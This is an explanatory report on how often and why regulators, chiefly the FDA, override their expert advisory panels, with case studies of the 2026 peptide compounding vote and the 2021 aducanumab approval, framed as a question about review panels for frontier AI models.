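# When regulators override their expert safety panels, and what that means for AI review panels

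## What advisory committees do and what it means to override one

An advisory committee is a standing panel of outside experts that gives a public agency recommendations but usually has no power to make decisions. Governments rely on these panels for technical questions where a mistake can kill people, such as whether a medicine's benefits justify its side effects, whether a reactor design is safe to build, how much soot to allow in city air, and which children should get a vaccine. Officials often follow the advice, and they override the panel when they decide against it.

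Much of the evidence about overrides comes from the United States, where federal panels generally have to meet in public and keep minutes. In *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview for Congress, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) counted 1,021 federal advisory committees in fiscal year 2023, 264 of them under the Department of Health and Human Services. Most do not advise on hazards like nuclear reactors. One covers grain inspection, for example, and another the Gettysburg battlefield park. Safety panels are a small part of the total, but overriding them can lead to deaths.

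Governments now face the same question with frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. If independent experts review one of these models and advise against its release, should officials be free to allow it anyway?

### Why agencies ask outsiders

The most obvious reason agencies use advisory committees is to get expertise they lack. No agency can have on staff a specialist in every rare muscle disease or every way a pipe can crack, and it needs each of them for only a few days a year. Expert members of US panels usually serve as "special government employees", a status limited to 130 days of work in any 365.

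Outsiders also bring independence. Agency reviewers deal with the same companies and superiors for years, while a university scientist depends on neither, if the agency has screened properly for financial ties. And a panel that debates in public makes the decision more credible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices, makes these arguments for its own panels. In its September announcement of a recruitment drive for new members, the FDA (2026) described the panels as a cornerstone of a transparent process, and its acting head praised their "independent expertise and rigorous scrutiny".

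An agency that needs only facts can call two consultants, and the FDA's rules do not treat an occasional meeting with consultants as an advisory committee. A committee adds a collective judgment, reached in public. An override therefore attracts much more notice than an official's disagreement with a consultant, and an agency that overrides its panel often loses some of the credibility it convened the panel to gain.

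### The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972

A House committee reported in 1970 that advisory groups had multiplied without an overall policy. Senators worried that advisers working out of public sight could exert a private influence on officials. Congress responded with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, now a chapter of the U.S. Code (*Federal Advisory Committees*, 2023).

The best-known rules in the Federal Advisory Committee Act concern openness. Committees meet in public, anyone interested may attend and file a statement, and the chair certifies detailed minutes. The government's implementing rule also requires at least 15 days' notice of meetings. An agency head may close part of a meeting, for example to protect trade secrets, but must give the reasons in writing. Committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve are exempt from the whole Act.

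The Act is looser on membership. A committee must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and its advice must reflect the committee's own judgment, free of inappropriate influence from special interests or from the official who appointed it. But Congress did not prescribe how members are appointed. Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that agency heads choose them unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, so the official who may later overrule a panel has usually picked it. The agency also controls the meetings. A federal officer must call or approve each one, approve its agenda and attend, and may adjourn it in the public interest. A committee that an agency has created expires after two years unless the agency renews it.

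Under the Act, committees serve "solely" for advice and a federal official makes the decision, "unless otherwise specifically provided by statute or Presidential directive". Congress can therefore give a panel authority beyond advice, which the committee's charter must specify. The Act does not require most agencies to give reasons when they reject advice. Only the president has such a duty. Within a year of a public report from a presidential committee, the president or a delegate must tell Congress what action will follow, or why none will.

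### From appointment to decision

Much of an FDA panel's influence depends on steps that the agency controls. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the health secretary, or the FDA commissioner by delegation, appoints the members from public nominations or any other source. Voting members of a technical committee must have expertise in its subject. The commissioner can remove a member for good cause, which includes missing too many meetings and showing a bias that interferes with objective advice.

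Appointments can determine a panel's recommendation before it meets, and a few are enough when the vote is close. In June 2026, Perrone (2026) reported on the membership of a panel that was to consider easing restrictions on several unapproved drugs popular with followers of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*. The next month, the panel narrowly backed wider use of four of them despite a lack of substantive evidence on benefit and safety, according to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026).

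Before the meeting, FDA staff send members briefing papers. The commissioner decides what is relevant, but members may ask for more, including the raw data behind a summary. The meeting normally opens with at least an hour for public comment, and the members then discuss the matter.

The FDA writes the questions its advisory committees vote on. In *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the agency recommends questions with few qualifiers, no leading phrases and no double negatives, and asks staff to put them in the briefing papers where possible. A chair who wants a vote on some other question should first clear it with FDA officials. The wording can affect the result. For example, most members of a panel reviewing one modest trial of a stroke drug might say no if asked "Does this trial show that the drug prevents strokes?", but the same people might say yes if asked "Do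 the benefits outweigh the risks for patients who cannot take any existing treatment?"

Members then vote simultaneously. The FDA adopted this practice because research on voting in turn had found that early votes can sway later ones. Staff read each member's name and vote into the record, and members may explain their votes. These explanations can be more useful than the tally, since members who vote the same way may have different reasons. A majority of the voting members present decides the question, and dissenters may file their own report. If the question confused members, the chair or the responsible FDA official may reword it and hold another vote.

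Not every meeting ends in a vote, and panels that discuss trial design typically don't take one. Robert Califf, as FDA commissioner, suggested that votes were useful but not always necessary. Other officials disagreed, and *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports their view that votes make a panel's deliberations clearer. For *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, the Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 current and former members, and 87 percent gave voting the top score for importance, though this was a small group with an obvious stake in the answer. Votes on products have continued. *This Week at FDA*, a summary from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, describes a 2026 meeting to vote on therapies for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma.

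The panel's role ends with its vote. The commissioner then "has sole discretion" over what to do next, under the section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*.

### What counts as an override

An override is a final agency decision that goes against the majority view of the agency's advisory committee on the same question and broadly the same evidence. Staff memos and draft rules do not count because they are not final, and a tied vote cannot be overridden because it has no majority. An agency can override a 7 to 6 vote, but siding with six of thirteen experts is much milder than defying a unanimous panel.

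The conditions about the question and the evidence cause most of the arguments, and three invented cases show why.

Suppose the FDA asks a panel whether a trial showed that a heart drug helps patients live longer, and the panel votes 10 to 2 that it did not. The agency then approves the drug because patients spent fewer days in hospital, a point it never put to a vote. By the definition this is not an override, since the panel did not vote on hospital stays. But an agency that writes its own questions could avoid an override by leaving one out, so it is fair to ask whether officials could have asked the panel about hospital stays at the meeting, and why they did not.

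Suppose a panel votes against a diabetes drug because of signs of liver damage. The company runs a second, larger trial, finds no such damage, and wins approval two years later. The agency has then decided on evidence that the panel never saw. The cut-off is easy to find under the FDA's rules because the panel's record closes when it gives its advice. The definition includes the word "broadly" to prevent abuse, so that a fresh statistical analysis of the old trial does not count as new evidence.

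In the last case, a panel votes 8 to 5 against approving a migraine drug for all adults, and the agency approves it only for people who have tried two other drugs without success. Whether this is an override depends on why the eight members voted no. If they feared a rare heart risk in people with mild migraine, the agency followed their advice by narrowing the approval. If they doubted that the drug worked at all, limiting it to fewer patients doesn't address their objection.

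Delay also makes it harder to tell whether an agency has overridden its panel. An agency that asks for another trial after a favorable vote has refused the product for now but may approve it three years later. Agreement rates, the share of panel votes that the agency's later action matched, therefore depend on how long after the vote they are measured.

An agency can override its panel in two ways. A permissive override allows something the panel advised against, and a restrictive override refuses or limits something the panel advised allowing. When a permissive override is a mistake, people are harmed by a product that experts had warned about, and reporters can find the victims. A mistaken restrictive override also hurts people, by denying them something that would have helped, but usually nobody can identify them. Officials therefore have some reason to fear permissive overrides more,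 regardless of which kind does more harm.

The definition doesn't depend on whether the regulator or the panel was right. If the FDA had rejected the July vote on peptides, that would have been a restrictive override, and quite possibly a sound decision.

### Five designs, from weakest to strongest

Legislators can leave an agency free to ignore a panel's advice, give the panel the final decision, or choose something in between. The table orders five designs by the panel's formal power.

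| Design | What the agency must do | Overrides still open to it | A real example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted if the agency wishes | Nothing | Both kinds | The FDA's Cellular, Tissue, and Gene Therapies Advisory Committee |
| Consultation required | Hear the panel before acting | Both kinds | The Technical Electronic Product Radiation Safety Standards Committee |
| Duty to explain | State its reasons for departing, which a court can review | Both kinds, with reasons | The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which advises the US Environmental Protection Agency |
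| One-way veto | Refuse whatever the panel refuses | Restrictive only | Research ethics boards, such as the FDA's own Research Involving Human Subjects Committee |
| Binding | Carry out the panel's decision | None | The Statutory Approvals Committee of Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority |

An agency with full discretion over consultation can choose not to ask its committee, and a count of overrides will not include those cases. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the FDA referred 55 percent of the drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee, and 6 percent in 2021. Mandatory consultation removes the option of not asking. For instance, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) provides for the radiation committee to give its advice before the commissioner sets a performance standard for an electronic product, though the agency may still reject all of that advice.

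Officials who must explain an override still make the decision, but they have to write down why the experts were wrong or why something else mattered more. They must be able to defend those reasons, which a judge may read.

The step from there to a one-way veto is the largest in the table, because it first gives a panel the power to stop something. A hospital cannot run an experiment that an ethics board has rejected, though it need not run one the board has approved. Panels with this power tend to fall outside the law on advisory committees. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope* gives the FDA's human-subjects committee as an example of a group that is not advisory, because its responsibility is mainly operational.

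Panels that make binding decisions are rare, and they tend to end up acting as the regulator. The British committee decides whether clinics may test embryos for a particular inherited disease, and its decisions don't need a minister's approval. But it sits inside the authority that licenses the clinics, so no separate agency can overrule it. The FDA's Public Board of Inquiry stops just short of making binding decisions. It hears a dispute as a tribunal would and prepares an "initial" decision.

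The ranking describes only formal power. A purely advisory panel whose meetings are televised may influence an agency more than a mandatory panel that gets no public attention. A panel's veto also does little to restrain an official who can replace its members.

### Who answers for the decision

The argument for giving the agency the final say is that it is accountable for the decision. If an approved drug injures people, the commissioner explains it to Congress, the agency defends the approval in court, and the president can dismiss the official who signed it. The panel members who voted for approval return to their regular jobs. They are not elected, and no one can sue them over their advice.

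Officials also have to weigh matters that a panel may know little about, such as the legal standard for approval, whether doctors will heed a warning on the label, and whether a company will finish a trial it has promised. Agencies choose panel members for their technical judgment, and a neurologist, for example, has no special authority on these matters.

The voting question mixes technical facts with value judgments. In its guidance, the FDA describes the questions it puts to panels as generally scientific, and lists a product's balance of risk and benefit among the subjects. How likely a drug is to cause bleeding in the brain is a scientific question, but whether a few months of slower decline are worth that risk is at least partly a value judgment. The agency asks for both in a single yes-or-no vote. An official who overrides such a vote may accept the panel's science but disagree with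 its values, or may reject the science and call it a difference of values. Outsiders can hardly tell which unless someone makes the official explain.

Officials can also be less accountable for an override in practice than on paper. Bascom and Cooper (2026), in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, reported that Sara Brenner would take over the agency after Kyle Diamantas, whose resignation took effect on December 4. He had held the post only since Marty Makary resigned in May. When the results of an override become clear years later, the person who made it may have left. The pressures that make officials answerable, from Congress, the White House, companies and patients, are also the ones that panels are supposed to be independent of.

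## How often the FDA departs from its advisers

The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' recommendations. Researchers who matched panel votes with later decisions have found agreement rates between 72 and 88 percent. The rate depends on the period studied, which meetings they counted, and how long after the vote they checked.

### The main counts

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) covered the whole agency, medical devices included, from 2008 to 2015. Of 759 committee meetings in those years, 404 had voting questions. The researchers analyzed 376 of these: 271 on new products, 78 on new uses for existing products and 27 on safety measures such as a stronger warning. For each meeting they picked a single yes-or-no question and checked what the FDA did within a year. The agency departed from the majority in 22 percent of cases. In 62 of those cases the FDA was more restrictive than its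 panel, and in 21 it was more permissive (Brennan 2019, *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*).

The FDA departed from its advisers more often on safety questions and when the panel was split. Departures were not associated with panel members' conflicts of interest, media coverage or statements by public speakers.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers a longer period but only the 18 committees on human drugs. These committees met 409 times from 2010 to 2021 and voted on a regulatory question at 325 of those meetings. The researchers excluded ties, first votes replaced by a second vote on the same drug, and a few votes that they could not classify or that concerned other matters. The FDA's position in November 2022 matched 262 of the remaining 298 votes, or 88 percent.

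Other recent counts give similar results. In *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found 85 percent agreement within 12 months, across 88 drug meetings. They treated three tied votes as disagreements, and without those the rate is also 88 percent. Daval and colleagues cite a count of 133 approval decisions from 2017 to 2022, with 86 percent agreement, but also an older count of new drugs from 1997 to 2006, with 72 percent.

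All these counts reduce a day of discussion to one question. Audrey Zhang told Brennan that the method misses the hesitation members express when they vote. Daval and colleagues counted a panel as favorable if it backed a drug for any use, and they could not systematically compare the use the FDA approved with the use the panel had in mind. So when the agency approves a drug the panel rejected, but for a narrower group, the decision counts as a departure even if the restriction addressed the panel's objection.

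### Is the FDA stricter or more lenient than its panels?

The two largest studies seem to contradict each other on whether the FDA's departures are mostly restrictive or permissive. Three-quarters of the departures Zhang and colleagues found were restrictive, but 26 of the 36 Daval and colleagues found were permissive. In those 26, the FDA approved 23 products or uses the panel had voted against and declined to take three safety measures the panel had recommended.

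Most of the contradiction comes from timing, because a refusal can be temporary and an approval usually is not. Zhang and colleagues used a one-year cutoff. By then the FDA had not approved 48 new products that its panels had favored, but it later approved 29 of them. Daval and colleagues checked new drugs one year after each vote and again in November 2022.

| Panel's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
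|---|---|---|
| In favor | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The totals are smaller in the last column because the researchers dropped eight votes that later votes replaced. After one year, the FDA looked much stricter than its panels, with 22 restrictive departures and 8 permissive ones. By November 2022, it looked much more lenient than them, with 5 restrictive departures and 20 permissive ones.

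The raw counts also exaggerate the FDA's strictness because panels vote yes far more often than no, which gives the agency more yes votes to depart from. The one-year departures in the table amount to 15 percent of favorable votes and 12 percent of unfavorable ones. The two rates are also close in the earlier study. According to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), the FDA was more restrictive after 23 percent of favorable votes. That implies roughly 270 favorable votes and 106 unfavorable ones, so the 21 permissive cases are about 20 percent of the unfavorable votes.

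Within a year of a vote, then, the FDA is only slightly more likely to depart from a yes than from a no. Its departures look more like inertia than caution. Thirteen of the 27 safety votes in the earlier study ended in disagreement, and in 12 of those the agency had not taken the recommended measure within a year. Including the products it had not approved, about 73 of the 83 departures were cases where the FDA didn't do something its panel had advised. Some of this is probably slowness. With their longer follow-up, Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's actions matched 23 of 26 safety votes, though their sample was different. Patients can still be injured while a warning is delayed.

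### What happens after a negative vote

A drug that a panel rejects still has a reasonable chance of approval. The FDA eventually approved 26 of the 66 new drugs that received a negative vote, including six that won a favorable second vote. Among approved drugs, the median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a favorable vote and 700 days after an unfavorable one.

An approval counts as an override only if the FDA had broadly the same evidence as the panel, so the delay between the meeting and the approval matters. Of the 20 drugs approved without a second vote, at least 12 were approved more than a year after the meeting, long enough for a company to run another trial or reanalyze an old one. Daval and colleagues think new evidence may explain many of the late approvals, but they did not check drug by drug. The eight approvals within a year are the most likely overrides, and they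 account for about 4 percent of all the panels' votes on new drugs.

FDA panels voted to delay or defer decisions on three cancer drugs until trial results came in. The FDA waited for the results on pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer, then approved the new use without going back to the panel. But it approved selinexor and olaparib before their results were available. The panel on selinexor, a treatment for multiple myeloma, had voted 8 to 5 to wait. Vinay Prasad, then at Oregon Health and Science University, criticized that approval, citing an 8.9 percent rate of fatal side effects attributed to the drug in its trial.

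Even when new evidence justifies a late approval, the panel usually has no part in judging it. The FDA took a drug back to a committee for a second approval vote only eight times in twelve years. Six of those drugs had lost the first vote, and the FDA approved all six after they won the second. The companies may have answered the panels' objections, or officials may have reconvened a panel mainly when they expected a yes. With so few cases, it is hard to tell which. But the record shows that panels do change their minds, so a second vote is not a formality.

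### Why agreement is so high

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high agreement rate. The panel may persuade the agency, the panel may predict what the agency was going to do anyway, or the agency may arrange the meeting to get the answer it wants. All three can be true at once, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

Agreement between the FDA and its panels is weak evidence that votes persuade officials, because both groups read the same trials. A drug with two large, clean trials will get a yes from both, and one with a single ambiguous trial will often get a no from both, without either group influencing the other. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, reviewed 15 empirical studies and found only one designed to estimate the influence of votes. In that study, Lavertu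 and Weimer (2011) used decisions from 1997 to 2006 and modeled both the FDA's choice to consult a panel and its approval decision. The larger the share of members voting yes, the more likely approval was and the faster it came. This is some evidence of persuasion, though an observational study can't fully account for the drug's quality, which members see but a statistical model mostly doesn't capture.

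FDA staff can also influence their advisers through the briefing papers they send before a vote. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, reported that the FDA's Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee had rarely if ever voted against the staff's written recommendation before July 2026. If staff views shape both the vote and the agency's decision, the two will almost always agree, and the panel will have had very little effect on the decision.

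The FDA can also arrange for agreement by choosing when to consult its advisers, what to ask them, and many of the people who vote. It did not reconvene its vaccine committee before authorizing a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, a step the committee had declined to endorse a few months earlier. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab on grounds that it had not asked its panel to consider. Half the members at the meetings Chaudhry and colleagues studied were temporary, brought in for a specific meeting because of their expertise. At seven of the 88 meetings, the permanent members as a group opposed a drug that the temporary members as a group favored, and the FDA approved it. The temporary members may well have known more about the disease, but choosing half the voters for each meeting gives the agency a lot of control over a close result.

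Lavertu and Weimer found that the FDA tended to consult panels when a drug was novel, the politics were difficult or its own staff were stretched. Officials who wanted easy agreement would have sent the easy drugs instead, which is one reason to doubt that selection explains all of the agreement between the FDA and its panels. Those decisions are two decades old, however, and by 2021 the FDA was sending very few new drugs to a panel. Forrest and colleagues suggest that if it picks those few selectively, the agreement rate may be "partly artifactual".

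To better test whether panels persuade the agency, researchers could use the staff's briefing papers to find meetings where the panel contradicted the staff. They could then check whether the final decision followed the panel or the staff. If the agency usually sided with the panel, that would be much stronger evidence of persuasion than any agreement rate.

### Fewer meetings

The drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in each of 2020 and 2021. Meetings on new drugs fell from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. Daval and colleagues suggest that the resources needed to prepare for meetings may have discouraged the agency from holding them, or that it may be relying more on its own reviewers and on industry experts. They give little weight to the pandemic as an explanation because the FDA held meetings online.

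The number of meetings seems to have kept falling. According to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, the investment bank Jefferies counted an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024 and seven in 2025. Jefferies' figures cannot be joined to those of Daval and colleagues, because for 2020 it counted only five meetings and they found 18.

Jefferies also reported that the FDA went against its advisers on three of the seven occasions in 2025, compared with 16 percent of the time from 2020 to 2024. The agency approved two cancer drugs, Blenrep and Zusduri, after negative votes, and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. Seven is a very small sample, so the increase may be due to chance. If the true rate were still 16 percent and each decision were independent, three or more departures in seven would happen about 9 percent of the time. The count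 comes from a note to investors and is worth checking against the FDA's own records.

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said he was considering whether to "abandon" committee meetings on specific drugs. He called them redundant and a lot of work for both the company and the agency. He appeared to back away from this in a later interview, and he resigned in November during an investigation into his personal conduct. Jefferies nonetheless treated the change as already decided, and noted that the FDA had announced no new meetings since August.

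The high agreement rate gives Tidmarsh's argument some support. If panels nearly always agree with the decision the agency was planning to make, their meetings rarely change the outcome, and companies spend months preparing for them. But the meetings also disclose trial results that might otherwise stay confidential, let patients and critics speak before the decision, and leave a public record of what independent experts thought. Without that record, nobody outside the agency could tell when an official had departed from expert opinion, so ending the meetings would eliminate overrides but leave the public less informed.

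In the summer of 2025, the FDA tried a substitute for its regular advisory committees. It held two "expert panels", one on antidepressants in pregnancy and one on hormone therapy for menopause, and medical experts criticized both as one-sided. The regular committees also had problems. One insider told BioSpace that a hiring freeze had kept the agency from recruiting temporary members with the right expertise for a May meeting on four cancer drug applications.

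Votes on individual products resumed in 2026, but the year's most disputed votes were on substances that had never gone through the approval process.

### The July 2026 vote on peptides

Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Some, such as insulin, are approved medicines. Others have become popular as injections for building muscle, healing injuries or slowing aging, though most of the data on them comes from animals. Compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines for individual patients on a doctor's prescription, want to supply these peptides, but to do so legally they need the FDA to add each one to a list of permitted ingredients, the "503A bulks list". In 2023 the agency instead placed more than a dozen peptides in a category for substances that may pose significant safety risks.

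Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who oversees the FDA, supports wider access to the peptides. In April 2026 the agency announced that it would remove them from the restricted category because their sponsors had withdrawn the nominations, and that it would refer them to the Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee. National Law Review's *Tiny Chains, Big Changes* (2026) cautioned that the removal alone did not permit compounding.

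The committee considered seven peptides on July 23 and 24, and FDA staff opposed all seven. Semuels (2026) explains in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* that the evidence was thin. For BPC-157, proposed as a treatment for ulcerative colitis, staff found one relevant trial, which appeared only as a meeting abstract. Its 46 participants took the substance as an enema, not an injection. For KPV, proposed for inflammatory conditions, staff found no human studies.

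By the end of the second day, the committee had backed six of the seven, including BPC-157 by a vote of 8 to 6 with one abstention. It rejected only emideltide, for which the evidence was especially weak.

The panel's membership explains much of this. ABC News' *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides* (2026) reported that six of the eight recently appointed members ran clinics that offer peptides. Semuels found that the yes votes on BPC-157 came largely from people who represent or advise telehealth companies, which stand to profit from wider use.

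The members who voted yes argued that people already buy these substances online from overseas sellers, with no doctor involved and no assurance of what is in the vial, so a licensed pharmacy would be safer. Haleem Mohammed, a panel member and chief medical officer of a men's telehealth company, said he worried that a no vote would push patients to that market. Adriane Fugh-Berman of Georgetown University answered in public testimony that the size of a market is a reason to study a product, not to legalize it. Who is right depends on how many current buyers would switch to pharmacies and how many new users a legal supply would attract. Trials of the substances could not settle that, even if good ones existed.

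The FDA has not made a final decision on the list, which requires a proposed rule, public comment and a final rule, but the government did not wait for one. Perrone (2026) reported in *Trump administration advances plan for peptide drugs favored by RFK Jr* that on October 15 the health department sent an "interim access policy" to the White House for review. Two weeks later the department filed a notice, *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (HHS, 2026), stating that it does not intend to act against pharmacies or doctors who compound the listed peptides during the rulemaking. The notice cites the committee's meetings and data on how widely people use peptides. It leaves open whether the FDA will propose adding "some or all" of them to the permanent list.

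The policy covers the same six peptides that the committee backed. In *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy*, Steinzor (2026) notes that the policy came from the secretary's office, not the FDA, that Kennedy signed it himself, and that opponents were already preparing legal challenges. A count of agreement rates would show the government following its outside experts on all seven substances, even though it overruled the FDA's own scientists. The committee is due to consider five more peptides before the end of February 2027.

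## Aducanumab, 2021: approval on a question the panel was not asked

In the peptide case, outside advisers backed substances that the FDA's scientists opposed. The reverse happened with aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Senior FDA officials favored it, but no member of the outside panel voted yes on the main question. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. It did so on a basis that the official leading its review had told the panel it was not using.

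### Two identical trials, two results

By 2020, the FDA had not approved a new treatment for Alzheimer's disease since 2003. A protein called amyloid beta builds up as plaques in patients' brains. Many researchers think amyloid helps cause the disease, so removing it should slow patients' decline. Others suspect that the plaques are largely a by-product. Aducanumab is an antibody, infused monthly, that binds to the plaques and helps the body clear them.

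In 2015 Biogen began two large trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. They enrolled 1,638 and 1,647 people at 348 sites in 20 countries, according to *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease*. All participants had amyloid in the brain and either mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. Biogen assigned them at random to a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 76 weeks.

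The main measure was the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 to 3. The total runs from 0 to 18, and a higher score is worse.

The plan included a futility analysis, a check partway through a trial on whether it still has a realistic chance of success. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* describes how the analysts pooled the data from both trials, which works well only if the trials are producing similar results. The projected chance of success was poor, and in March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials. Only about 55 percent of the participants completed them.

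But data had kept arriving after the cut-off for the futility analysis, and in October 2019 Biogen announced that EMERGE had succeeded after all. The table compares the high dose with placebo after 78 weeks. The EMERGE scores come from *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*, and the other figures from Biogen's published results.

| Trial | Worsening on placebo | Worsening on high dose | Difference | p-value |
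|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE | 1.74 points | 1.35 points | 0.39 less (22%) | 0.012 |
| ENGAGE | 1.56 points | 1.59 points | 0.03 more (2%) | 0.833 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The high dose met that standard in EMERGE but missed it by a wide margin in ENGAGE, and the low dose missed it in both trials.

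Even the good result, from EMERGE, was small. The average benefit over 18 months was less than the smallest change a clinician can record, which is half a point in one area. The Associated Press (2020) noted in *FDA panel reviews 1st new Alzheimer's drug in 2 decades* that it was unclear what this would mean for living independently or recognizing family. The drug was also known to cause brain swelling, which scans showed in about 35 percent of people on the high dose. The swelling usually caused no symptoms but was occasionally serious.

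Biogen blamed the trials' conflicting results on dosing. During the trials it had relaxed its rules, so that people who developed swelling could resume treatment and carriers of a gene that raises the risk of swelling could move up to the full dose. ENGAGE had enrolled people earlier, so fewer of them benefited from the change. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that 22 percent of participants reached full dosing in ENGAGE and 29 percent in EMERGE.

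The FDA's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, was unconvinced and wanted another trial. *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*, an article on Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, covered the argument that the placebo group in EMERGE had worsened more than the one in ENGAGE, which could by itself make the drug look effective. By a rough calculation, if EMERGE's placebo patients had declined only as much as ENGAGE's, the drug's advantage would have fallen from 0.39 points to 0.21. The existing data could not settle either explanation, because Biogen and the FDA looked for reasons only after seeing the results.

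### The FDA and Biogen work together

Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, met Biogen's head of research at a conference in Philadelphia in May 2019, two months after the trials stopped. They discussed the data, and Dunn suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting, on June 14, the agency and the company agreed to analyze the trials together.

After an 18-month investigation, the U.S. House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce (2022) counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, as reported in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*. More than 40 were meetings of a joint working group. The FDA had no official record of at least 66 of the calls and exchanges, and Biogen kept the notes of the working-group meetings and emailed them to the agency.

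The FDA encourages frequent contact with companies, and helping one make sense of confusing data on a fatal disease is a reasonable use of its time. An internal FDA review accepted that argument, though it found the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects". It cited Dunn's view that EMERGE might be "a home run". The House committees replied that the FDA had agreed to the joint work before anyone had done the analyses that could support such optimism. When Biogen applied for approval in July 2020, the FDA's neurologists were judging a case they had helped build.

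In September 2019, the agency's statistical reviewer told colleagues that the evidence fell short of the legal standard. From about October, the collaboration's working group stopped inviting the agency's statisticians.

The FDA's statisticians also saw the panel's briefing document late, receiving a draft two or three days before their comments were due. The FDA and the company normally write separate documents so that panel members can compare them. For aducanumab they wrote one together, a format that only the FDA's cancer office had used before, and only when reviewers broadly agreed. Biogen saw drafts of the FDA's responses to its claims. In October 2020 FDA staff asked the company to move into its own section a paragraph that the agency had written. The internal review later concluded that the joint document "was not an appropriate approach in this instance".

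### Four votes on November 6, 2020

Eleven members of the Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee met online. The FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) for the meeting lists four questions to be put to a vote, each with the options yes, no and uncertain. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, 2025), gives the results.

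| What the FDA asked, in short | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed "without regard for" ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does PRIME, an earlier and smaller trial, provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| In light of all this, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

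These questions had many of the qualifiers and leading phrases that the FDA's voting guidance discourages. In the first vote, the FDA asked members to ignore a failed trial of the same drug with the same design. The last question began with 33 words of reasons to say yes. Members still voted no, which shows that an agency can't always get the answer it wants by writing the question. They refused to consider EMERGE apart from ENGAGE, according to RAPS in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*.

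The FDA did not ask the panel whether to approve the drug, but its last question, whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, came close. Companies usually need two good trials to prove that a drug works, or one exceptionally strong trial with other support. Without EMERGE, Biogen had nothing to offer in its place.

The panel also did not vote on whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients. When the question came up at the meeting, Dunn told members that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy".

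### The switch to accelerated approval

A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory or imaging measure that researchers use in place of how patients feel, function or survive. Trials can often measure a surrogate years before those outcomes. In some cancers, for example, the FDA accepts evidence that a drug shrinks tumors without waiting to see whether patients live longer.

Since 1992, accelerated approval has let the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease on this kind of evidence. The company must show that the drug affects the surrogate and that the effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. It must then run a trial to confirm the benefit while patients are already taking the drug. Neither Congress nor the FDA has defined "reasonably likely." By the end of 2023, the FDA's drug center had approved 307 drugs this way, HHS OIG found.

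A measure can track a disease without controlling it. A drug that brings down a fever, for example, may leave the infection untouched. The FDA therefore needs evidence that changing a surrogate changes what happens to patients before it relies on that surrogate. But in its February 2018 guidance to companies on Alzheimer's disease, still in force when it approved aducanumab, the agency wrote that there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on markers such as amyloid would predict benefit.

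For nine months after Biogen applied, FDA staff treated aducanumab as a candidate for traditional approval. On April 7, 2021, an internal council of senior experts received that plan unfavorably. Serious discussion of accelerated approval then began, according to the House committees. On April 26 the drug center's leaders met to consider it, and most of those present supported it. The director of the Office of Biostatistics opposed any approval, and Advisory Board (2021), a health care research firm, reported that one official abstained. Two days after the meeting, the FDA told Biogen about the accelerated route. It announced the approval on June 7.

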